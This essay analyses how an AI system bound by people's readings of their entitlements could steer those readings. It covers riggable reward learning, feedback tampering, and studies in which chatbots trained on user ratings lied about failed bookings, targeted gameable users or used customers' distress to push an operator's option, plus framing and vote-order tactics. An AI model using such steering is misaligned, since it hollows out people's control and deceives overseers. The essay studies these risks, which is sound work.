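# How a capable AI could steer people's readings of their own entitlements

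## Who decides what an entitlement means, and how that decision could be captured

An entitlement is something one party owes another under a standing rule or promise, such as wages, a pension, or a patient's cover under a health plan. The person or group owed it is the holder, and the party that owes it is the duty-bearer. Such rules and promises use general words, and cases keep arising that the words do not settle. Somebody then has to say what the entitlement covers, and their answer is called a reading.

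Duty-bearers have so far been people, firms and governments, but an AI system could become one, for instance by running the institution that pays. Giving each holder of a guarantee the final say on what it means would be a natural way to keep people in charge. But the holder also needs someone to put the question, supply the facts and set out the options, and the AI system is the obvious candidate. If the way it does this work determines her answer, she has only nominal control, even though her answer is binding.

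### Interpretation as a power

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) broke rights down into a few basic relations. Leif Wenar gives the standard definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005). A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to her wages and her employer's duty to pay them are therefore the same relation. A has a power if and only if A can change her own or someone else's claims, duties or other such relations. Wenar's example is a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck and so gives him a new duty.

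An entitlement is fundamentally a claim. Interpretive authority, the authority to give a reading that binds the duty-bearer, is a power over that claim and the matching duty. A reading is supposed to report what the duty was all along, but a final reading changes what the duty-bearer must do whether or not it is correct, much as an umpire's call stands even when the replay shows that the ball was in. If the holder alone has this power, she also has what Hohfeld called an immunity, meaning that the duty-bearer cannot change the terms by giving its own reading.

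Hohfeld's relations describe who has the authority to change a duty, but not what causes that person to use it. If a landowner's neighbour persuades her to sell her land, the land changes hands even though only she had the legal power to sell it. An AI system could persuade the holder of a power in the same way, leaving both her power and her immunity formally intact.

### Why not let the duty-bearer decide

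The oldest reason not to let a party interpret its own duty is that it can shrink the duty, even to nothing. Thomas Hobbes gave the logic in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651): "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." Whoever can bind himself can also release himself. Hobbes thought a sovereign should have this power, but a promise from someone who has it gives no security to the person relying on it.

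Three centuries later, Judge Hersch Lauterpacht applied the same logic to a treaty obligation in his separate opinion in the Norwegian Loans case (International Court of Justice [ICJ], 1957). In its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, France had excluded matters within its national jurisdiction "as understood by" the French government. When France sued Norway over payments to French bondholders, Norway was entitled to invoke the same exception, and did. Lauterpacht argued that France had accepted an obligation only to the extent that France alone judged it had, and concluded, "This means that it has undertaken no obligation." He considered the declaration a statement of political purpose with no legal force.

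The other reason is bias, which does harm even when the duty-bearer is sincere. In the United States, an employer or insurer often both decides whether a worker qualifies for a benefit and pays it "out of its own pocket", in the Supreme Court's words, excerpted in BenefitsLink's *Text of Opinion* (2008). The court held in *Metropolitan Life Insurance v. Glenn* that this dual role creates a conflict of interest, but its remedy was mild. Where a plan gives the administrator discretion, the administrator keeps it, and a reviewing court weighs the conflict as one factor in deciding whether the administrator abused that discretion.

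Treaty 6, which the Crown and First Nations in western Canada concluded in 1876, shows both problems. The Crown promised to keep a "medicine chest" at the house of each Indian agent, the government's local official, for use at that agent's direction. In a famine or epidemic, it would give as much help as its Chief Superintendent thought necessary. The Crown's own officials would therefore judge how much it owed. Canada's National Collaborating Centre for Indigenous Health describes the later court cases in its report on the treaty right to health. In 1935 Chief George Dreaver sought repayment of money that the government had deducted from his band for medicines. The Crown replied that it had discretion over which supplies were free. The court disagreed and read the clause as covering all medicines, drugs and medical supplies. In two later cases, Johnston and Swimmer, magistrates also included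 hospital care, but appeal courts reversed both decisions. The appeal court in Swimmer held that "medicine chest" meant a medicine chest in the agent's house. In 1999 a federal court called this literal reading wrong and said that the clause might well require a full range of contemporary medical services.

The dispute continues. According to a short summary from the NCCIH, the federal government holds that the clause means a "first aid kit". *Current Treaty Issues* reports the First Nations' reply that a chest in the agent's care was the best health coverage available at the time, so a government that holds to the literal object has abandoned the spirit of the promise. The Alberta Medical Association's *Understanding Treaties and First Nations Health* finds that the many court cases have resolved little. One promise by one government can't show that duty-bearers always interpret their duties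 narrowly, but it does show that honest-looking readings of two words can differ widely, and that a lot of money can depend on which reading is chosen.

None of this yet proves that the holder should decide. She also has a stake, because a broad reading benefits her and burdens someone else. The rule against judging one's own cause therefore counts against her too, and taken alone it favours a neutral court. Two further considerations favour the holder. First, *Two Theories of Rights* (2020), a reposted encyclopedia text, explains that will theorists think the purpose of a right is to make its holder "a small scale sovereign" with control over another's duty. That control is weak if she cannot say what the duty covers. Second, where AI systems run most institutions, the neutral court may depend on the same systems as the duty-bearer.

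Under the interest theory, a rival to the will theory, rights exist to serve the holder's interests. Someone who favours it could ask why a system that understands a person's interests better than she does should not interpret her rights for her. The case for letting the holder interpret her own rights is therefore weaker than the case against letting the duty-bearer interpret them. Canadian treaty law offers a middle course, in which courts interpret the treaties but must resolve ambiguities in favour of the Indigenous parties. The next question is whether the holder, assuming she has the authority to interpret her rights, could keep it in practice.

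### An invented example

In this example, which is invented along with the numbers below, an AI system owes every person "the means of a full life". Some years after the promise, a new medical treatment arrives, and each person has to say whether the guarantee covers it. The three available readings differ in what the AI system must hand over, and so in what it has left for other purposes.

| Reading | What the guarantee covers | Is the new treatment owed? | Free resources left to the AI |
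|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | What existed when the promise was made | No | 10 units |
| Middle | What most people now have | Only once most people have it | 5 units |
| Broad | Anything available that the person wants | Yes, to anyone who wants it | 1 unit |

A thoughtful person might give any of the three readings, and might give a different one next month. The narrow reading keeps to what the parties could have had in mind, the middle one keeps the holder on a par with her neighbours, and the broad one gives the word "full" its strongest meaning. This openness makes the holder's authority worth having, and it also gives the AI system room to influence her.

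### The argument step by step

1. The holder's answer binds the AI system.
2. Her answer depends in part on the frame (the wording, order and context of the question), on the information she has, and on the options in front of her.
3. The AI system supplies the frame, the information and the options.
4. It can predict how changes in them would change her answer.
5. It has a stake, a settled opinion or a trained habit that favours one answer.
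6. So it can select the answer, and something in it favours doing so.

The first premise is a rule that people stipulate when they set up the guarantee. The next four are empirical. Premise 2 is about human psychology and premise 4 is about what AI systems can do. For both, the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Premise 3 depends on how people build the arrangement, which they could change. Premise 5 is about a particular system, so whether it is true could vary between systems.

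Let *a* be the presentation that the AI system chooses and *b* be everything else that affects the holder's answer, such as her values, her memories and what her sister told her. Her reading is then some function *f*(*a*, *b*). With *b* fixed, the presentations open to the system produce a set of possible readings. If the set contains only "broad", the system can't steer this holder by presentation, whatever its goals. If it contains both "broad" and "narrow", a system that knows *f* well enough to tell which presentations lead to which reading can choose her answer. Premise 2 is the claim that, for many holders, the set contains more than one reading.

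A change of wording need not sway most holders to affect many people. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that it moves 5 holders in 100 from the broad reading to the narrow one. In a population of a million, that is 50,000 people, and none of them could tell from their own case that the wording had influenced them.

Premise 5 combines a stake, a settled opinion and a trained habit. The stake is the plainest, since the narrow reading leaves the system with ten units and the broad one leaves it with one. (A later question is whether being bound by the holder's answer itself creates a motive to influence it, which is the problem of a "riggable" learning process.) A system with a settled opinion may gain nothing and simply be convinced that the middle reading is right for people. A trained habit needs no motive. If training happened to reward phrasings that bring conversations to a quick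 and contented end, the system may lean towards whichever reading people accept most readily. The holder is no better off in that case, but premise 4 is also unnecessary, since a system can tilt answers without predicting anything, and "select" in the conclusion should become "settle".

Commerce already offers a rough parallel to premises 3 and 5. In *The Future of Human Agency*, a Pew Research Center collection of expert opinion, Stephen Downes (2023) argued that people will lack control over the choices available to them because vendors use AI to design the menus customers pick from. He compared these menus to a restaurant's specials of the day, saying they may reflect the customer's past purchases but mostly serve the vendor's needs. This is an opinion, unsupported by any measurement of how much such menus influence people.

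### What sets steering apart

Steering is any influence short of force, intended or not, on which reading the holder gives. Cruder ways of defeating her authority are easier to spot. In open override, the holder says "broad" and the AI system withholds the treatment anyway, so comparing her answer with the system's conduct exposes the breach. In coercion, the system threatens her. It might let her know, for example, that people who choose the broad reading will wait longer for everything else. She then knows that someone is forcing her choice, even if she can't prove it.

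Lying counts as steering, since it involves no force, but it is the easy case. If the system tells the holder that a treatment failed its trials when it passed them, an auditor can find the false statement, and a rule against false statements covers it. The case is harder when every sentence is true, nobody is threatened, and the system then does exactly what the holder said. An auditor who checked the record would find a free and informed decision. Hobbes worried that "by the craft of an interpreter" a law could acquire a meaning contrary to the sovereign's, so that the interpreter became the legislator. Here the holder is the official interpreter, but her assistant exercises the craft. Whether all such influence counts as manipulation is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.

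### The claim that every choice would be predetermined

Some people think the problem goes much further than contested readings. The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, whose author says they are confused about the question, sets out the view that human control would have to be an illusion if a superintelligence existed. On this view, the system would be so good at manipulating people that any "choice" before humanity "will be predetermined". Even a well-meaning superintelligence could at most preserve people's experience of deciding.

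The post assumes that the system predicts a person better than she predicts herself, and that it understands the world and human psychology well enough to bring about whatever outcome it wants. A commenter pointed out a third assumption, that for every choice to be fixed, the system must also care about every choice. If it judged a sip of water at 10:04:22 to be very slightly better than one three seconds later, it would have to arrange for the earlier sip. A system with some "slack" in its preferences could foresee what a person will decide without trying to influence the decision.

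The second assumption is also stronger than it looks. Another post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, argues this with a function like the one above. Even if a person's actions are a function of her inputs and some combination of inputs produces the action the system wants, the one input the system controls may produce that action only when the other inputs take certain values. The system would then have to arrange those as well. A commenter on the first post added that chaotic dynamics might put parts of human affairs beyond any finite intelligence's control.

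A commenter on that post proposed an AI system that could manipulate people but "is programmed not to want to". The commenter granted that all choices are predetermined in the sense that physics is deterministic, but held that people would still be deciding with brains the system had not tampered with. The post's author doubted that this means anything, because a system that could get people to ask for any outcome without coercing them would have to treat the human skull as a black box that nothing may influence. The objection has some force, because a system that answers questions can't avoid influencing the person who asks. But it can avoid choosing its words according to the conclusion they will lead that person to, and a system that is indifferent between the readings has no reason to choose them that way. Indifference removes the stake and the opinion in premise 5, but not the trained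 habit.

The strong claim assumes that an AI system could foresee a person's whole life and arrange everything that reaches her, and nobody in the discussion offers evidence that a system could do this. The argument about entitlements requires much less. To shift an undecided person's reading of "the means of a full life" from broad to narrow, a system only has to know which of two fair-sounding questions to ask her.

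## Why a system bound by the holder's answer may gain by influencing it

Premise 5 of the argument was that something in the AI system favours one answer. This can be true even if a designer tries to avoid it by building a system with no aims of its own, which finds out what the holder says and carries it out. Such a system takes its goal from the holder's answer. If it also earns credit for achieving that goal, it does better when she gives it an easy one, so making her answer binding gives the system a reason to influence it.

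### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that start acting while they are still learning what to aim for. Their example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so he asks one parent and adopts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed in, so he scores 10 with that goal and 1 with medicine. If he knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", and he cares only about his final score, he asks his mother. By choosing which parent to ask, he chooses the goal he is supposed to be learning from them.

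A history *h* is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and a reward function *R* gives each complete history a score. An environment *μ* determines how the world responds to each action (here, what each parent would answer). The agent starts with a prior *ξ*, its beliefs about which environment it is in. A learning process *ρ* is a set of probabilities P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*), each the chance that *R* is the right goal after history *h*.

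A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles the goal, so that the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be some rule *η* that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment only, such that for every *R* and every complete history *h*

P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ P(*R* | *η*, *μ*) · P(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*), summing over environments *μ*.

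A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift the goal on average. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions after history *h*, each weighted by its probability P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*). Then, starting from any partial history *k*, the quantity

Σ P(*h* | *k*, *π*, *ξ*) · *e*(*h*), summing over complete histories *h*,

must come out the same for every policy *π*, meaning every way the agent might choose its actions. If it doesn't, the process is *riggable*. The child who knows what each parent will say has a riggable process, because asking his mother makes the average goal "banker" and asking his father makes it "doctor".

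Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of conduct feedback tampering, meaning influencing the feedback that trains or updates an agent's reward function. In their example, an agent on a grid is meant to gather diamonds, but its program initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square would correct the program. The agent can also walk onto squares that change the rewards directly, and its best plan is to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding and then collect both.

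They also give a test for the incentive. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's action, through the event, to the reward. There is no incentive without such a path, but a path doesn't guarantee one. A binding answer creates such a path because what the system says affects the holder's reading, and her reading affects how well the system can score.

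### Two questions about one promise

Suppose the AI system in the running example can ask the holder either of two fair-sounding questions. The past question is what "the means of a full life" covered when the parties made the promise, and the present question is what a full life requires today. We leave out the middle reading and assume the system scores 10 if she answers "narrow" and 1 if she answers "broad". Whether the process is riggable then depends on what the system believes about her.

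| What the system believes | Learning process | Expected score, past question | Expected score, present question |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the same answer to both, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| She answers "narrow" to the past question and "broad" to the present one | Riggable | 10 | 1 |
| Her two answers are independent, each equally likely to be either | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.5 | 5.5 |

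If she gives the same answer under both frames, either question reveals the reading she already holds. The system would score better if she said "narrow", but neither question can make her say it. If the system knows that the two questions yield different answers, it chooses her reading by choosing which question to ask, just as the child chose his career.

When the answers to the two questions are independent, there are four equally common types of holder: those who always say "narrow", those who always say "broad", and two mixed types whose answer depends on the question. The system has a half chance of hearing "narrow" whichever question it asks, so it can't push the average. But the process still isn't uninfluenceable. Suppose some rule *η* assigned a reading to a holder who would answer "narrow" to the past question and "broad" to the present one. If the system asks the past question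 and hears "narrow", the goal becomes "narrow" with certainty, whether the holder is this mixed type or the always-narrow type. The probability that *η* gives "narrow", averaged over these two types, must therefore be 1, so it must be 1 for each. By the same reasoning, the present question requires *η* to give the mixed type "broad" with certainty. No rule can do both, so this holder has no reading for the system to discover.

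In that case, the system's ignorance of her type protects her. If it can tell the types apart, perhaps from how a holder has talked about other promises, it can get three of the four types to answer "narrow" and raise its expected score from 5.5 to 7.75. Better prediction (premise 4 of the argument) therefore makes an unriggable process riggable.

### What an unriggable process still allows

An agent can abuse an unriggable process even without better prediction. Armstrong and colleagues show this with chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white and earns a reward if white wins, or plays black and earns a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Swapping leaves the probability of each reward function at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing on purpose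 is much easier than winning.

The same could happen with an entitlement. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that half of all holders need a treatment that costs the system 9 units and half need one that costs 1. Under one wording, those who need the costlier treatment answer "broad" and the rest answer "narrow". Under another, the answers are reversed. The system must choose one wording for everybody before it knows who needs which treatment. Half of the holders answer "broad" under both wordings, but the system keeps an average of 5.5 units per person under the first and 9.5 under the second. An auditor who checked only whether the wording changed the share of "broad" answers would find nothing wrong.

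According to a theorem in the same paper, every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and a weaker form of the converse also holds. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined on a large enough set of environments, with the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every complete history. An agent that maximises expected reward responds only to those averages, so it behaves identically under both processes.

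This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the replacement process may contain goals that nobody holds. When answers are independent, it assigns the always-narrow holder one and a half times the narrow goal minus half the broad goal, and assigns each mixed type an even blend of narrow and broad. When the answer is "narrow", the system averages these two assigned goals and gets exactly the narrow goal, though no holder ever described her entitlement as the first of them. The theorem shows that the system's behaviour is equivalent, but does not show whether the system has respected anyone's reading.

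### Paying for the easier goal

A riggable process can also lead a system to accept a sure loss on every goal it might have, in order to be judged by an easier one. Suppose that the past question needs a long presentation, which takes 1 unit from the system's score whatever the holder answers. The system will still ask it, because it then ends up with the narrow goal and a score of 10 − 1 = 9, whereas the present question would leave it with the broad goal and a score of 1. Yet the past question scores lower than the present one on both goals, with 9 instead of 10 on the narrow goal and 0 instead of 1 on the broad goal.

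Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never takes a sure loss of this kind. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the best policy into such a loss. A rigging agent may therefore waste nothing under its current payoffs, but it would waste resources under some other payoffs. For an entitlement, the waste could come out of the pool that pays for the treatments.

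Their simulations showed that an agent can also rig the process by not asking. They placed the career problem on a small grid, with money to the north worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south worth 1 to a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They then used a simple learning algorithm to train agents on it 1,000 times for each set-up. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them both. Its goal stayed an even mix of the two careers as long as it hadn't asked, so it went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by that mixed goal, but −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it. A system that expects the answer "broad" however it phrases the question has the same reason to leave a holder's entitlement undecided for as long as it can.

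### Obeying the answer she would have given

The paper's remedy is a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to something the agent can't affect. The paper illustrates this with three instructions about an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone wrote in it an hour ago can't change its goal. An agent that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can change its goal by writing the note itself. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note doesn't change it. In general, the designers fix a default policy, work out which histories that policy would produce in each environment, and let those histories determine the goal.

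The AI system would be instructed to honour the reading the holder would have given had it not acted. But somebody still has to ask her, so the default must include a question. In the simulations, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the default was to walk to her. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he stood closer, and by the mother's standard it earned 2.45 on average, against 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. Likewise, if a holder's answer depends on the question, whoever writes the default question determines her reading. That is an improvement if the writer has less at stake than the AI system, but the decision is still not hers.

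The method can also hold people to views they have given up. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose a holder says "broad" because the AI system truthfully told her that the new treatment works. She would have said "narrow" without the system, so the system acts on "narrow". The method therefore excludes good information along with bad influence. It also leaves an incentive to learn more about what she would have said, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate people to do so.

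Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking". But the point of giving holders the final say was to let them decide cases that nobody foresaw, and to change their minds. If they can reinterpret their entitlements at any time, they can modify the process while it runs, so by the same argument it will almost certainly be riggable.

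### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the holder's actual answer in force and change how the system evaluates its actions. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's reading of her entitlement fits this description well, because nobody wants to program in the correct reading and the choice of question may shift it. They train the agent to maximise only those effects of its actions on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the trainer computes the reward as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under a default action.

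In the running example, suppose the holder would say "broad" if the system followed its default. The system then scores both questions as if she will say "broad", so each earns 1 and it has no reason to prefer the past question. If she says "narrow" instead, the system acts on "narrow", whereas the counterfactual method would still have acted on "broad".

The paper illustrates this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route. When the path-specific agent acted at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short route. The paper describes this flexibility as desirable in many cases. But it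 also means that a system that accidentally shifts a holder's reading will go on to benefit from the shift.

Accidental influence may also be large. In a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, users grew more interested in whatever the service showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, but didn't stop it, and preferences drifted even when the service picked articles at random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that undirected behaviour is unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political views might qualify because they already withstand pressure from many sides. A holder who has never thought about what "a full life" includes may not have that resistance.

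The method also requires a causal diagram of the situation and some way of observing psychological states such as beliefs. Experiments can identify the quantities involved only for effects over a single step. For effects over more steps, designers must rely on simulation or further assumptions. Somebody has to decide which parts of a person's mind count as delicate, which the authors describe as a complicated ethical question.

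### Steering that nobody planned

So far, the agent has worked out which question benefits it most. The trained habit in premise 5 requires no such calculation. Such a habit can form wherever people's reactions determine which behaviour training rewards.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been safety-trained. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle until satisfaction levelled off. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tried: therapy-like talk, booking assistance, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

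The booking setting comes closest to an entitlement. A user asked for a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to divert users from booking instead. A system that owes people something it can't deliver could likewise persuade them to want less, even if it can't lie about the failure.

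A model can learn to target susceptible users even when they are rare. In the therapy setting, the researchers varied the share of "gameable" users, who would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. When these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Mixing safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to help. The models often scored about the same on standard tests of flattery and toxicity as they had before this training, so anyone who relied on average scores would probably have missed the problem.

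When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice by citing the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's output, and the researchers had not used written reasoning in training. Still, an inspector who searched a system's written reasoning for a plan to shrink entitlements might find only sincere-sounding concern for the holder.

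These experiments all used simulated users whose reactions the researchers had specified, and the researchers call the action-advice set-up unrealistic. They reproduced the finding on Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small. The experiments therefore show what such training can produce, but not how often it does so in products.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later extended this result to models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

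*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and the assistant Claude, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These included conversations in which users hand moral judgments over to the assistant. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs up than average. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer also did not reliably penalise such behaviour. Training on approval would favour steering under these conditions, but the study doesn't show that it did, and Sharma and colleagues point out that people may simply like to defer.

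### Would a system trained to honour entitlements have a stake?

Someone could reply that choosing scores of 10 and 1 assumes the conclusion, because a system trained to honour entitlements has no use for leftover resources and so no reason to prefer one of the holder's possible readings over another. This reply would be right about incentives if every reading earned the system the same score, since the system would then be indifferent between them.

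Equal scores are hard to arrange, however. Nobody gave the child a special interest in banking; he could just score more easily on that goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trainers score a system by the share of entitlements it fulfils. Because some treatments are scarce, it can fulfil 99% under the narrow reading but only 80% under the broad one. The system then scores higher when people ask for less, although it keeps nothing for itself. Trainers could instead score it against the best achievable result under each reading, but they would need an estimate of that result that didn't come from the system.

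The reply works better for a different design, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. The system's goal is to follow what the holder really means, and it treats her answers as evidence of that. Under their assumptions, its only incentive to influence her answers is to make them more informative, so it gains by asking the clearest question it can. But nobody can observe her meaning directly, so the designers must specify in advance how her answers relate to it. If they get this wrong, the system may dismiss a sincere answer as noise. More importantly, an answer that the system may discount no longer binds it, so the holder gains an honest interpreter but loses her authority over the interpretation. And if her answer depends on how the question is asked, she may have had no prior meaning for the system to find.

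Whoever deploys a system can also give it a stake after training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models the role of a company's customer assistant. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to promote the other. In one case, an airline passenger who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, the assistant cited the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take it.

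Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or financial strain to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with one. Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether it would have influenced real customers. Their results are evidence against assuming that a helpful model will stay neutral when its operator has an interest in the answer. GPT-6.1-sol's results suggest that a model can stay neutral, but the study tested it with a plain instruction to promote one option, which is easier to recognise and refuse than a scoring rule that happens to favour the cheaper reading.

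## Framing the question and arranging the options

A system that benefits from one reading of an entitlement still needs a way to get the holder to choose it. The least conspicuous ways are to choose the question's wording, the order of the options, and what happens if the holder never replies. Someone has to make these choices whenever the holder is asked, and a system can make them without stating anything false. Premise 2 of the argument is that such choices change people's answers. The evidence for this goes back to the 1940s and is much stronger for some of these choices than for others.

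### The words of the question

In 1941 Donald Rugg compared two survey questions about free speech. One asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, so the same share of respondents should have opposed the speeches under either wording. Yet 75% said the country should not allow them, while only 54% said it should forbid them. If the two groups of respondents were alike, the wording determined the answers of at least 21% of people. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, among others, later found the same asymmetry.

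Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) proposes that people who don't care much either way will endorse neither forbidding nor allowing, and so answer "no" to both questions. Their "no" counts against the speeches when the question is about allowing them, but in favour when it is about forbidding them. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation.

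If undecided people tend to answer "no", the wording of a yes-or-no question determines which reading they adopt. In the running example, suppose the AI system asks a holder with no settled view, "Is this treatment essential?" The holder hesitates to use so strong a word, answers "no", and ends up with the narrow reading. If the system had asked whether it would be acceptable to leave the treatment out, the same hesitation would have led to a "no" and the broad reading.

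"What does a full life require?" works differently because it mentions no treatment and sets no threshold, so the holder has to supply both. She might list her health, her friends and being able to work, and the treatment then counts if she needs it for any of them. This question probably leads to broader readings than "Is this treatment essential?", although nobody seems to have compared the two. Her list is not yet a reading, so someone still has to classify it as "narrow", "middle" or "broad". If the AI system does this, it gets a second chance to influence the result.

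Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes from experiments that respondents hold similar attitudes whichever verb they see, but translate them differently into the available answers. On this account, neither question is less valid. That may reassure a pollster, who can ask both questions and adjust for the difference. It helps the holder less, because the AI system is bound by her answer and not the attitude behind it, so her entitlement can shrink without her changing her mind.

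### Two descriptions of the same outcome

The wording of the options can matter as much as the wording of the question. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs. One would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% and the gamble by 28%. When other respondents read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with the certain option described as 400 people dying, most chose the gamble.

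An AI system could apply this to the guarantee almost unchanged. Suppose that 600 holders have the same disease, that existing care will save 200 of them, and that the new treatment has a one-third chance of saving everyone. The narrow reading covers only the existing care. If the holders react as the experiment's subjects did, most will favor the narrow reading when the system describes the outcomes in terms of survivors, and the broad one when it describes them in terms of deaths. Both descriptions are true, and each implies the other. But the experiment's subjects were choosing a policy for strangers in an imaginary case, and they had no promise to interpret. Holders might pay more attention to the wording of the promise and less to the arithmetic.

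Tversky and Kahneman held that a rational person's preference between two options should not reverse when the frame changes. They compared the effect of a frame to the effect of perspective on how large an object looks. The comparison suggests a remedy, since someone unsure which of two mountains is taller can walk round them or measure them. But the remedy works only if the person already has a preference to measure, and psychologists including Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct one when asked.

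Holders construct their answers to different degrees. One whose sister died because she couldn't get the new treatment will probably say "broad" however the question is worded, while one who has never thought about the question has to put together an answer from whatever is at hand, including the question itself. Like the mixed type of holder described earlier, the second holder has no prior reading for the system to discover, so designers can't define neutral wording as the wording that brings out her true answer. They would have to defend it in some other way, for instance by showing that she would still accept the answer after seeing the alternatives.

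### Who sets the order of the votes

Some guarantees belong to a group, such as a town or a people, and the group needs a procedure for choosing one reading. Suppose the group has three parts of equal size, which rank the broad (B), middle (M) and narrow (N) readings as follows.

| Part of the group | Ranking | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | B, M, N | More cover is better |
| Second | M, N, B | People should have what their neighbours have, and failing that should ask for little |
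| Third | N, B, M | The original terms are best, but any extension should be a plain rule that needs no measuring of what "most people" have |

Each ranking makes sense by itself. But if the group compares the readings two at a time, the first and third parts prefer B to M, the first and second prefer M to N, and the second and third prefer N to B. Every reading loses to another by two to one, so the majority preference is circular.

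Somebody must then decide which pair the group votes on first. If the first vote is B against M, B wins and then loses to N. If it is M against N, M wins and then loses to B. If it is N against B, N wins and then loses to M. The reading left out of the first vote always wins. An AI system steering the group toward the narrow reading therefore only has to hold it back until the final vote. It can word each question plainly, and the record will show two fair votes with clear majorities.

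The same cycle can arise within one person. Suppose a holder judges the readings by generosity, equality with her neighbours and loyalty to the original terms, and these three criteria rank the readings as the three parts of the group do. If she prefers whichever reading wins on two of the three criteria, her answer will depend on the order in which someone presents the pairs to her.

The circle arises because the third part of the group ranks the middle reading last. If it ranked the readings N, M, B instead, M would beat both of the others and would win whatever the order of the votes. Duncan Black showed in 1958 that such a majority winner exists whenever the voters' favourite positions lie along a single line and each voter prefers options closer to her own. A majority winner is no longer assured when the options differ in more than one respect. Readings of a guarantee can easily differ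 in this way, since one may cover more treatments while another has shorter waits.

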